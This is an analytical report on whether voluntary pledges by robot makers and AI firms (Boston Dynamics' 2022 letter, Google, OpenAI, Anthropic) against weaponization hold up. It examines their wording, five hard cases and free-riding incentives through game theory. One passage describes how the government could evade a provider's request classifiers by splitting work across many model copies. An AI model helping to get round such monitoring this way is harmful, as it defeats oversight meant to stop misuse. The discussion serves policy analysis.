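# How durable are voluntary corporate pledges not to weaponize AI and robots?

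## The pledges and what it means for one to last

Since 2014, some robot makers and artificial intelligence companies have publicly pledged not to let their products become weapons. No law required these pledges. A company may generally sell a walking robot or a language model to its own country's army, and no treaty specifically bans weapons that pick their own targets. Governments have discussed such a treaty at the United Nations for years, but a 2021 meeting ended without consensus, partly because the United States, Britain and Russia objected, according to NPR's *Some leading robot makers are pledging not to weaponize them* (2022).

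A pledge is a public promise by a company not to do something the law allows. The company usually gives up little when it makes the pledge, but gives up more later, when a customer with a large budget asks for what it promised not to provide, or when a rival starts selling it. This report is about how long pledges hold from that point on.

A general-purpose robot is a mobile machine that its maker sells for many jobs and did not design as a weapon. The best known is Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics. Its uses include detecting hazardous gas, inspecting unexploded bombs, searching for survivors and checking buildings after a fire, according to the company's *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities*. The problem is that a robot that can carry a camera up a staircase can also carry a gun up it. Weaponizing a product means mounting a weapon on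 it or building it into a system that selects or attacks targets.

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude don't fire weapons, but armies use them to analyze intelligence, plan operations and write code. Their makers set limits through usage policies, which are published rules on what customers may do with the models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who enters something into its products, including people who reach Claude through another firm's software. If a customer breaks the rules, Anthropic may slow, suspend or end that customer's access. It may also write different limits into contracts with certain governments. A usage policy formally binds the customer, and it works as a pledge only because the company implies that it will turn away people who break it. The company can also rewrite the policy whenever it likes. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen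 entries since February 2021.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Engineers and lawyers disagree on where this category begins. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a 2019 Red Cross report that found no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems. The American military's policy, Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons but prohibits neither, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for both. A robot dog with a rifle that a soldier fires by remote control is a weaponized robot but not an autonomous weapon, so a company's pledge against only autonomous weapons does not cover it.

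### Six pledges

The table lists the main pledges by date. Some cover robots and others cover software, but only the robot makers' 2022 letter is specifically about mounting weapons on a machine.

| Date | Maker | Promise | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2014 | Clearpath Robotics (Canada) | Not to make weaponized robots that kill without a human decision | No withdrawal announced; Clearpath also signed the 2018 pledge and the 2022 letter |
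| June 7, 2018 | Google | Not to design or deploy AI for weapons | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
| July 18, 2018 | Companies, institutions and individuals, through the Future of Life Institute | Not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons | Online, and still open to new signatures in April 2026 |
| October 6, 2022 | Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics, Unitree Robotics | Not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or support others who do | Wording unchanged on a signatory's website in July 2026 |
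| In force until January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | No use of its models for "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | Military clause gone; weapons ban remains, with exceptions that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Stated publicly February 26, 2026 | Anthropic | No use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | Kept; the Pentagon has blacklisted the company |

Clearpath had 56 employees when it published its open letter, and its clients included the Canadian and American defence departments. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, reproduced the letter in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) and believed that no company had made such a declaration before. The pledge was openly narrow from the start. Clearpath defined a "killer robot" as a system "where a human does not make the final decision" to take a potentially lethal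 action, and said it would go on supplying autonomous machines to armies, especially for logistics, reconnaissance and search and rescue.

Google wrote its AI principles under pressure from its staff. The company had been building software to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. In June Google published a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions. In the same document it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and veterans'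 healthcare. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, did not specify how the company would be held to the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

The widest of the six pledges is the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. Its signatories undertake to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, as a stopgap until governments pass laws. More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the institute announced the pledge (Future of Life Institute, 2018), and the number of signatures later passed 5,200. Signatories include Google DeepMind, Clearpath and Elon Musk. They also include universities, learned societies, venture funds and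 the Sisters of St. Francis, most of which would not have built weapons anyway.

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The revised policy still forbade using the service to develop weapons but no longer included the words "military and warfare."

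Anthropic's limits began as contract terms with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They became a public promise when the department demanded that Anthropic remove them and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use an AI model for every purpose the law allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He conceded that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense but argued that current AI systems are too unreliable to run them. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026), Anthropic had also built safeguards for both limits into its models, which makes these the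 only limits in the table that had a technical barrier from the start of the dispute.

### Where the 2022 letter came from

In 2022 people began posting videos of guns strapped to walking robots that anyone could buy. Some videos showed viewers how to attach the guns, and some of the robots came from companies that later signed the letter, as Crowe (2022) reported in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*. The signatories mention these "makeshift efforts" in the letter. Boston Dynamics gave the videos as its reason for signing, according to Robotics 24/7's *Major robotics vendor sign letter denouncing weaponizing general purpose robots*.

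The videos were probably not the only cause. Open Robotics, a software organization among the six, had been worried for longer. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, Scott described a year of discussion with colleagues at Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and elsewhere. The companies were also open about a commercial motive. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* carries the full text, in which the signatories warn that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, told the outlet that for society to accept these machines "the public needs to know they can trust it". This gives some reason to expect the letter to last, since a maker of warehouse and inspection robots loses sales if customers come to associate its products with shootings. That reason weakens for any company that finds a better market elsewhere.

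The six companies pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They also pledged to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse and the rest of the industry to make similar promises.

The letter names no one to run the pledge. There is no secretariat to keep the list of members and receive complaints, so a person who saw a signatory's robot with a rifle on it could complain only to the signatory. There is also no inspector, so each company judges its own conduct, and no penalty, not even expulsion. The letter has no end date either. That matters less than the other three gaps and may look like a strength, but it means the companies never have to decide in public whether to renew, and a signatory can simply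 stop talking about the letter.

Boston Dynamics' terms of sale separately forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate people or animals, a rule that predates the letter. The signatories conceded in the letter that their commitment "alone is not enough", and Boston Dynamics later helped draft a Massachusetts bill on the subject.

### What it means for a pledge to last

A pledge is durable if it still constrains a company after keeping it starts to hurt its business, so a pledge's age proves little. Clearpath's letter is twelve years old, but that is evidence of durability only if the company has turned down a large order for an autonomous weapon in that time. Anthropic's public stand is less than a year old and is much better evidence. Its limits were still in place after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and a federal appeals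 court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A pledge can fail in three ways. The most obvious is withdrawal. Google took the weapons and surveillance clauses off its principles page in February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, defended the change in a blog post that pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. Hassabis had personally signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge in 2018. That pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons, while Google's old clause covered weapons in general, so the narrower promise could outlast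 the broader one without strictly contradicting the change. Withdrawal is at least public, which allowed Amnesty International to call Google's decision "shameful".

A company can also narrow a pledge by rewording it or interpreting it more loosely, which is harder to see. OpenAI's changelog for January 10, 2024 records only an update to make the policies "clearer" and to give more guidance on particular services. Readers had to compare the two versions, as in the screenshots in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, to see what had been removed. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, replied that the move from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room to support military operations short of weapons development,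 narrowly defined. Her reading has held up. OpenAI's current national security principles list uses related to targeting as "not categorically disallowed", subject to stricter review and to human judgment over the use of force.

In the third kind of failure, the company keeps its pledge intact but others arm its product. At about the time of the robot makers' letter, a robot dog with a grenade launcher appeared at a Russian arms fair, and The Independent reported that it looked like a modified machine from Unitree, one of the six signatories. The arming can also happen within the same corporate group. Hyundai owns both Boston Dynamics and Hyundai Rotem, a defense manufacturer that never signed. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* pointed out that Hyundai Rotem was developing a legged robot with unmanned weapons and had described another of its military robots as a derivative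 of Spot.

Much of the disagreement about whether pledges work comes from confusing three questions: whether the text survives, whether the company complies, and whether fewer weapons are made. The text of ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* was still on the Swiss company's website in July 2026, and it matches the letter that Axios printed in 2022 except for punctuation. On compliance, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it would enforce its ban on military use, which was still on its page at the time. On weapons, Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) noted that within two months of the robot makers' letter, a Chinese company that had not signed it had shown a robot dog with a machine gun on its back that a drone could drop into place.

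A pledge that does well on one of these questions may not do well on the next. Anthropic has kept the text of its pledge and, as far as the public record shows, honored it. Yet by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). This is substitution, in which another supplier takes the work that a signatory refuses. The switch may have delayed the Pentagon's work, cost it money and changed what some of the systems do, but it is weak evidence that anyone went without the technology.

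The text of a pledge can be useful even when compliance is in doubt. Human Rights Watch thought it unclear how far Google had followed its 2018 principles, but observed that Google's workers had at least been able to cite them. Some did so in September 2022, when they joined Palestinian activists in protesting Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google replied that the project was for everyday government work such as finance and healthcare, and was "not directed to highly sensitive or classified workloads".

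## What the wording permits

Google in effect told the Project Nimbus protesters that the contract fell outside the principles they were citing. Companies can often give that answer in good faith, because a pledge's wording determines in advance which projects would violate it. The relevant parts of a clause are the product it covers, the actor it binds, the use it forbids and the exceptions it makes. A loose word in any of these can allow a project, even if the rest of the clause is strict.

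### The robot makers' letter

The central promise of the 2022 letter, which Crowe reprinted in full, is "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". In the same sentence, the signatories extend the promise to "the software we develop that enables advanced robotics" and say they "will not support others to do so".

The letter does not define an advanced-mobility general-purpose robot. It comes closest in a passage about machines that are "widely available to the public" and able to get into places where people live and work. Spot clearly qualifies, but a machine that a signatory designs for an army from the start does not, because it isn't general-purpose. The promise about software is broader, since it covers the signatories' code without specifying which robot the code runs on.

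The pledge's "we" means the six companies that signed, not a parent company or a sister company such as Hyundai Rotem. The pledge covers weaponization by anyone else only through the word "support", which the signatories also left undefined. They ask the rest of the industry to pledge not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons, a longer list than the one they accepted themselves. A company that sells a robot with an open mounting rail to a buyer it has doubts about may well be enabling a weapon, but it is harder to say whether it is supporting one.

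The promise about customers is weaker: "When possible, we will carefully review our customers' intended applications". The company decides when a review is possible, and "intended" limits the review to what the buyer plans, or claims to plan, at the time of the sale. Whoever ends up with the robot may use it quite differently.

The closest thing to an exception is a sentence in which the signatories say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use "to defend themselves and uphold their laws". This could mean only that the companies won't campaign against tanks and armed drones, or it could mean that they are free to arm their own robots for a government. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the sentence gives an opinion about other people's products and doesn't qualify the promise. But each signatory interprets the letter for itself, and a company approached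 by a defense ministry would have a reason to prefer the broad reading.

### Five hard cases

The letter permits a signatory to sell an army a walking robot for looking around corners, because the robot carries a camera and no weapon. A signatory could have armies as its best customers without breaking the pledge.

The signatories wrote about "adding weapons to robots", so the most natural reading permits an unarmed robot to send the position of a house to an artillery battery. If weaponizing includes building a robot into a system that attacks targets, the maker is in breach. The difference between these readings matters in current wars. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes strikes in Ukraine as coordinated packages in which reconnaissance drones work alongside bombers and one-way attack drones. The strikes depend on the reconnaissance drones, which are unarmed.

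The line between permitted and banned uses is clearer for police robots. Boston Dynamics supports the use of Spot to investigate suspicious packages, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Robotics companies call on policymakers not to weaponize robots*. The letter's ban covers an armed police robot even if an officer pulls the trigger, because it applies to "remotely or autonomously operated" machines. This makes it stricter on this point than pledges that cover only autonomous weapons. A signatory that wanted to sell an armed robot to a police force could rely only on the phrase "uphold their laws" to justify the sale.

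If a buyer mounts a rifle on a robot after delivery, the maker has not weaponized it and breaks the pledge only if it supported the buyer. Selling the robot without knowing the buyer's plans is probably not support, but continuing to send spare parts and software updates after seeing a video of the armed robot probably is. The letter does not require the maker to cut the buyer off, though. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale offer more protection because they bind the buyer directly.

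The last case is a separate model that a signatory builds for the military. Since that machine isn't general-purpose, the main promise does not cover it. The promise about software might, if the armed model uses the same walking code as the civilian one, although a signatory could reply that the whole sentence concerns general-purpose robots. This looks like the most valuable gap in the letter, because a company that wants defense money need not withdraw its signature if it can open a second product line.

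### Google's 2018 ban and Anthropic's limits

Google's 2018 ban had the opposite gap, because it depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation". It clearly covered a purpose-built weapon but not a general AI model, even if some of the model's users worked in a targeting cell, because injury was not the model's principal purpose. The words "directly facilitate" might have covered software that picks targets, but Google could have disputed the meaning of "directly".

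Google drew roughly the same line a year after dropping its ban. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg and described in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. In April it agreed to give the Pentagon access to its general Gemini models on classified networks.

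Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, forbid few uses. Dario Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those with no human in the loop at all, so the limit permits software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The military has used Claude this way. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Claude helped Project Maven, now a Palantir product, support target selection in the Iran conflict.

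Anthropic's two limits have no qualifiers. The Pentagon first offered to accept them with phrases like "as appropriate" attached, according to reporting in The Atlantic cited in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, and later agreed to drop those phrases. The talks then stalled over the analysis of bulk data about Americans. Anthropic was apparently willing to permit many uses, provided that nobody could reinterpret the remaining limits.

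### Why OpenAI's ban follows Pentagon policy

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the company's red lines and the main contract language. The red line on weapons is broad, barring any use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language is narrower and works in steps.

1. The opening sentence lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Whatever the law allows, the contract allows, unless a later sentence takes it away.
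2. A later sentence does so. The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons".
3. That sentence then adds a condition. The ban applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
4. For any given weapon, then, someone has to find a rule that requires human control. Congress has not regulated autonomous weapons specifically, as far as the contributors to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* know. They are anonymous readers of the blog who consulted a specialist in national security law. That leaves the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09.
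5. If the directive does not require human control of that weapon, the condition fails, and the opening sentence permits the use.

So what the wording permits depends entirely on the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its main rule, on "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to designers. A commander can exercise that judgment well before an attack by deciding where and when to release a weapon. The directive also sets out how an autonomous weapon gets approved, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every shot.

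The approval process is fairly demanding. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. Lawyers review it too. But some autonomous weapons skip the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the army's scout robot either. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but still called it an inadequate response to the risks.

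The department has a reasonable argument for leaving "appropriate" open. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A ship under missile attack has seconds to decide, while a patrol may have an hour. The contributors to Astral Codex Ten agree that some automatic missile defenses are clearly appropriate. They object that the institution deciding what is appropriate is also the one that wants to use the weapon. That objection seems decisive for a contract, because a limit set by the customer restrains the customer very little.

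The definitions are also unclear in borderline cases. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the operator's choice of the formation also covers hunting the tanks one by one, the swarm still counts as semi-autonomous; otherwise, it has become an autonomous weapon mid-flight. The directive does not settle which reading is correct, and OpenAI's clause depends on the answer.

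The clause still has some value because it turns a breach of Pentagon policy into a breach of contract, which gives OpenAI grounds to terminate. Tan thinks the directive, read naturally, means that the military does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the department has never stated this outright. If so, the clause restricts the department little today, and its value depends on future rules.

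Those rules could become looser or stricter. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how he would limit the risks of a revision that "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress passed it, OpenAI's ban would arguably expand without any change to the contract. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong guardrails in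 the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

OpenAI amended its contract on March 2, 2026, but only on surveillance. The new language bars intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through data the government buys, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Even with the word "intentionally", the surveillance ban sets a limit independent of Pentagon policy, which still determines what the weapons sentence prohibits.

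### OpenAI's case for layers

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because the contract is one of several layers of protection. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "not looking for loopholes", according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. He also conceded that much depended on the details.

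OpenAI maintains that a future government cannot loosen the limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in the sentence about testing weapons. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", and the opening sentence refers to "applicable law", both without a date. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, says the company meant the law at the time of signing. The specialist whom Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted found that reading very doubtful. Even if the contract did fix the rules at signing, it would preserve only the 2023 directive, which already allows autonomous weapons.

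The argument from cloud-only deployment is better. OpenAI keeps its models in data centers and does not install them on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone. CSIS explains that most drones become useless when jamming cuts their link to an operator, so a drone meant to fight through jamming needs its decision software on board. OpenAI's policy keeps its models out of such drones. Understanding AI adds that today's largest models need too much computing power to fit easily in a drone, so the short-term stakes are modest. But a drone with a working link can receive targeting decisions from a server, and The Decoder points out that a connection to a server does not guarantee that a human is involved in those decisions.

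OpenAI also runs its own classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. This may be the most important layer, since a classifier could in principle block something that the contract's wording allows. Astral Codex Ten took a similar view, that the red lines could hold only if OpenAI may block some lawful uses, and OpenAI had not published any contract language that gives it this power. In practice, the government could also split surveillance work among many copies of a model so that no copy had enough context to recognize the program, as Understanding AI notes. The same method would work for targeting. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. It is unclear whether a classifier update that starts refusing a military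 task would count as disabling the model.

The last layer consists of OpenAI engineers with security clearances, who work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers. They might notice misuse that a classifier misses. But exposing a classified program could end their careers and get them into legal trouble, so Understanding AI considers this a lot to ask of them.

Targeting support is the hardest test for these layers because it needs no model on the weapon. Suppose a model in a data center reads drone footage, marks likely targets and ranks them, and an officer approves each strike. The directive classifies a weapon system that works this way as semi-autonomous, since it counts cueing and prioritizing targets as compatible with operator control. The contract therefore permits the work. The model would already be running in the cloud, the classifiers would have no red line to enforce,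 and a cleared engineer who reviewed the work would see lawful use. The strikes would go ahead even if every layer worked as designed. OpenAI does not hide this, since its national security principles leave targeting uses open to approval, but a reader who had seen only the red lines might not expect it.

CSIS would close part of this gap by having the Pentagon treat any software that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon in its own right, wherever it runs. The proposal aims to speed up military autonomy, but it would also widen the senior review. Software that only advises an officer would still fall outside the definition.

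Mulligan argues that critics who prefer Anthropic's terms because they distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts have no reason to think Anthropic's restrictions would have held either. She is right that wording alone can't guarantee compliance, least of all on a classified network. The Decoder answers that Anthropic wanted explicit exclusions because they leave less to interpret, and this seems the better argument. To get around Anthropic's limit, the government would have to break it or redefine "fully autonomous" implausibly, whereas under OpenAI's clause it would only have to change its own policy or rely on the current one.

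### Google's 2026 contract and the five cases

Google's April contract is the only AI text here that mentions target selection, but it does the least to restrict it. As The Next Web quotes it, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection)" without appropriate human oversight and control. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" carries no legal weight, so ignoring it would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily put a person between identifying a target and the order to fire. The Decoder, which reports both opinions, also says that the contract gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions, and that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters on request. OpenAI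 says it kept control of its filters.

The table shows how each text applies to the five cases. The results for the AI companies assume that the robot runs on the company's model or feeds data to it.

| Case | Robot makers' letter (2022) | Google's ban (2018–2025) | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract (2026) | Google's contract (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed army scout robot | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
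| Robot that relays targeting data | Probably permits | Unclear; turns on "directly facilitate" | Permits if a person stays in the loop | Permits if a person picks the targets; otherwise follows Pentagon policy | Discourages without "appropriate" oversight |
| Police robot | Permits unarmed; forbids armed, unless the exception reads widely | Permits unarmed; forbids armed | Permits, even armed, if an officer is in control | Forbids domestic policing except where the law allows it | No term on policing |
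| Rifle added by the buyer | Binds the maker only if it helps | Unclear; turns on "implementation" | Permits if a person fires | Permits if a person fires; otherwise follows Pentagon policy | Permits if a person fires; otherwise discourages |
| Separate model built for the military | Permits, unless an armed version reuses the maker's software | Forbids if its main purpose is to injure | Forbids only full autonomy | Probably needs a new agreement | Probably needs a new agreement |

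## Why companies free-ride on a shared promise

A company can have good reasons to break a pledge, or never to sign it, even if the pledge is tightly worded. Those reasons depend partly on its competitors, because much of the benefit of one company's restraint goes to other companies.

On December 3, 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers grew wary of anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. Dave Buzelli, then a vice-president of Dow Chemical, recalled realizing that however well Dow performed, "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King quote him in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) to illustrate a reputation commons, the shared reputation of an industry, which one company's misconduct damages for all. Companies share a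 reputation because outsiders can't easily tell one firm from another.

Most people who see a video of a rifle on a walking robot couldn't name the manufacturer, so the video may make them trust Boston Dynamics' Spot less even if Boston Dynamics had nothing to do with it. Likewise, a company that refuses to arm its robots helps every company that sells them, but it alone loses the military contract. This tempts companies to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without giving up contracts themselves.

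### Ten firms and a pledge

A small example shows how strong the temptation to free-ride is. Ten firms make walking robots. If one pledges not to weaponize them, every firm, including that one, gains public trust worth 1, but the pledging firm loses contracts worth 4. The table shows one firm's payoff, depending on what the other nine do.

| Other firms that pledge | This firm pledges | This firm does not |
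|---|---|---|
| All nine | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 |
| Four | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 |
| None | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |

The firm is always better off by 3 if it doesn't pledge, because its own pledge brings it 1 and costs it 4. The other firms face the same choice, so nobody pledges and everybody gets 0, although each of the ten would get 6 if they all pledged. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty of more than 3 for firms that don't pledge would restore restraint, as would a benefit of more than 3 that only pledging firms receive. Both remedies work because the firms have a common interest in restraint, which disappears if the forgone contracts are worth more than 10. In that case, each firm would end up below zero even if all ten pledged, so they would have no reason to penalize one another, and only an outsider such as a legislature could restrain them.

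The military contracts that signatories forgo are probably getting more valuable, because the Pentagon has begun to follow Ukraine in using ground robots more widely (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). A robot maker that lost little revenue by signing a pledge in 2022 may be losing a lot by 2027.

Free-riding doesn't always stop firms from cooperating. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a pollution target voluntarily, and finds that some firms still have an incentive to take part. Suppose a government will pass a law that costs each of the ten robot makers 5 unless at least six of them pledge. If exactly six have pledged, each of them gets 6 − 4 = 2. A firm that pulls out triggers the law and gets 5 − 5 = 0, so it stays in. The other four get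 6 each and would get only 3 by joining. The pledge survives with four free riders, as long as the firms believe the government will pass the law.

The robot makers' 2022 letter has no such threat behind it. The signatories themselves asked for a law, which makes sense for companies that already bear the cost of restraint and want their rivals to bear it too.

The example also assumes that trust grows steadily with each pledge, which may be too optimistic. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, which depends on the worst performer. Suppose the ten firms each get 10 in trust if all of them pledge and nothing otherwise. No firm can then free-ride, because dropping out would lose it 10 to save 4. But a single firm that doesn't care about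 public trust can deprive the other nine of the benefit by refusing to pledge.

### Repeated dealings and secret work

Companies deal with each other for years, so if one firm breaks its pledge, the others may stop keeping theirs. How much that matters to the firm depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit received a period from now. A patient firm has a δ close to 1, while a startup that may run out of cash within a year has a much lower one.

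Suppose the ten firms all keep their pledges until one breaks its pledge, after which nobody pledges again. A firm that keeps its pledge gets 6 in every period, which is worth 6/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A firm that breaks it gets 9 once and nothing afterwards. A firm therefore does at least as well by keeping its pledge if 6/(1 − δ) is at least 9, or δ is at least one third. Most companies that expect to be in business next year would meet that condition.

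The calculation assumes that the others notice the breach at once. If it stays hidden for T periods, the firm collects 9 in each, a total of 9(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Keeping the pledge is then worth at least as much as cheating only if δ^T is at least one third. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the pledge is worth 60, while cheating is worth 58.6 if it stays hidden for ten periods and 61.8 if it stays hidden for eleven. The firm therefore gains by cheating only if the breach stays hidden for more than ten periods. With a discount factor of 0.7, the limit is three periods.

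Higher stakes also shorten the time that cheating must stay hidden to be worthwhile. If the forgone contracts are worth 7 instead of 4, δ^T must be at least two thirds to prevent cheating, and even the patient firm with δ = 0.9 will cheat if it expects to hide it for four periods.

These results apply directly to secret military work. An armed robot is hard to hide once soldiers take it outdoors or a salesman shows it at an arms fair, but an officer's use of a language model on a classified network can stay secret for decades. As T grows, δ^T falls toward zero, and eventually no firm is patient enough to benefit from restraint. News of the contract itself often gets out, as it did with Google's classified deal in April 2026, but rivals then learn only that the company sold access, not whether anyone used the model to pick targets.

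Secrecy also hurts honest companies. A company that keeps its promise on a classified network has trouble proving it, so it earns little more trust than one that breaks its promise. Fear of rivals' reactions therefore can't keep companies to a promise about classified use. The promise has to depend on something else, such as technical limits the company controls or employees inside the program who would object.

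Even for visible breaches, the example exaggerates the punishment. After one firm defects, the remaining nine still get 9 − 4 = 5 each, which they would lose by abandoning their own pledges, so the defector can expect them to keep theirs. Similarly, Anthropic still held to its limits a year after Google dropped its weapons clause. Rivals have few other ways to punish a defector, because antitrust law restricts joint action by competitors against another firm.

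### What happened to chemical companies' share prices

After Bhopal, the American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, and from 1990 its main trade association required its members to take part. Barnett and King used share prices to test whether the reputation commons existed and whether the code protected it. They studied 735 companies with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared the share prices of all the other companies over the next five days with the prices predicted from the wider market's movement.

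Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of the code it cost them about 1.1 percent, and afterwards the loss was negligible. Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4 percent per accident on average. In the late 1980s, then, investors seem to have punished other companies in the same business almost as much as the one that had the accident.

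The code protected non-members as well as members. Once it existed, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry, but members were no safer from other companies' accidents than non-members were. A chemical company could therefore stay out, pay nothing and get the same protection, like the lone defector in the example.

The study is good evidence that one firm's conduct affects the value of others, but weaker evidence that the code caused the recovery, because it compares one industry before and after the code. Only about 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal. Public fear might also have faded without any code, though Barnett and King found no significant effect when they added the time since Bhopal to their model.

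Share prices also measure investors' fears rather than how safely companies behave. Members of Responsible Care did not cut their pollution faster than other companies. Barnett and King think the code probably worked through openness, with members running thousands of plant tours and the trade association spending millions on advertising. A weapons pledge could reassure the public in the same way without changing what companies sell.

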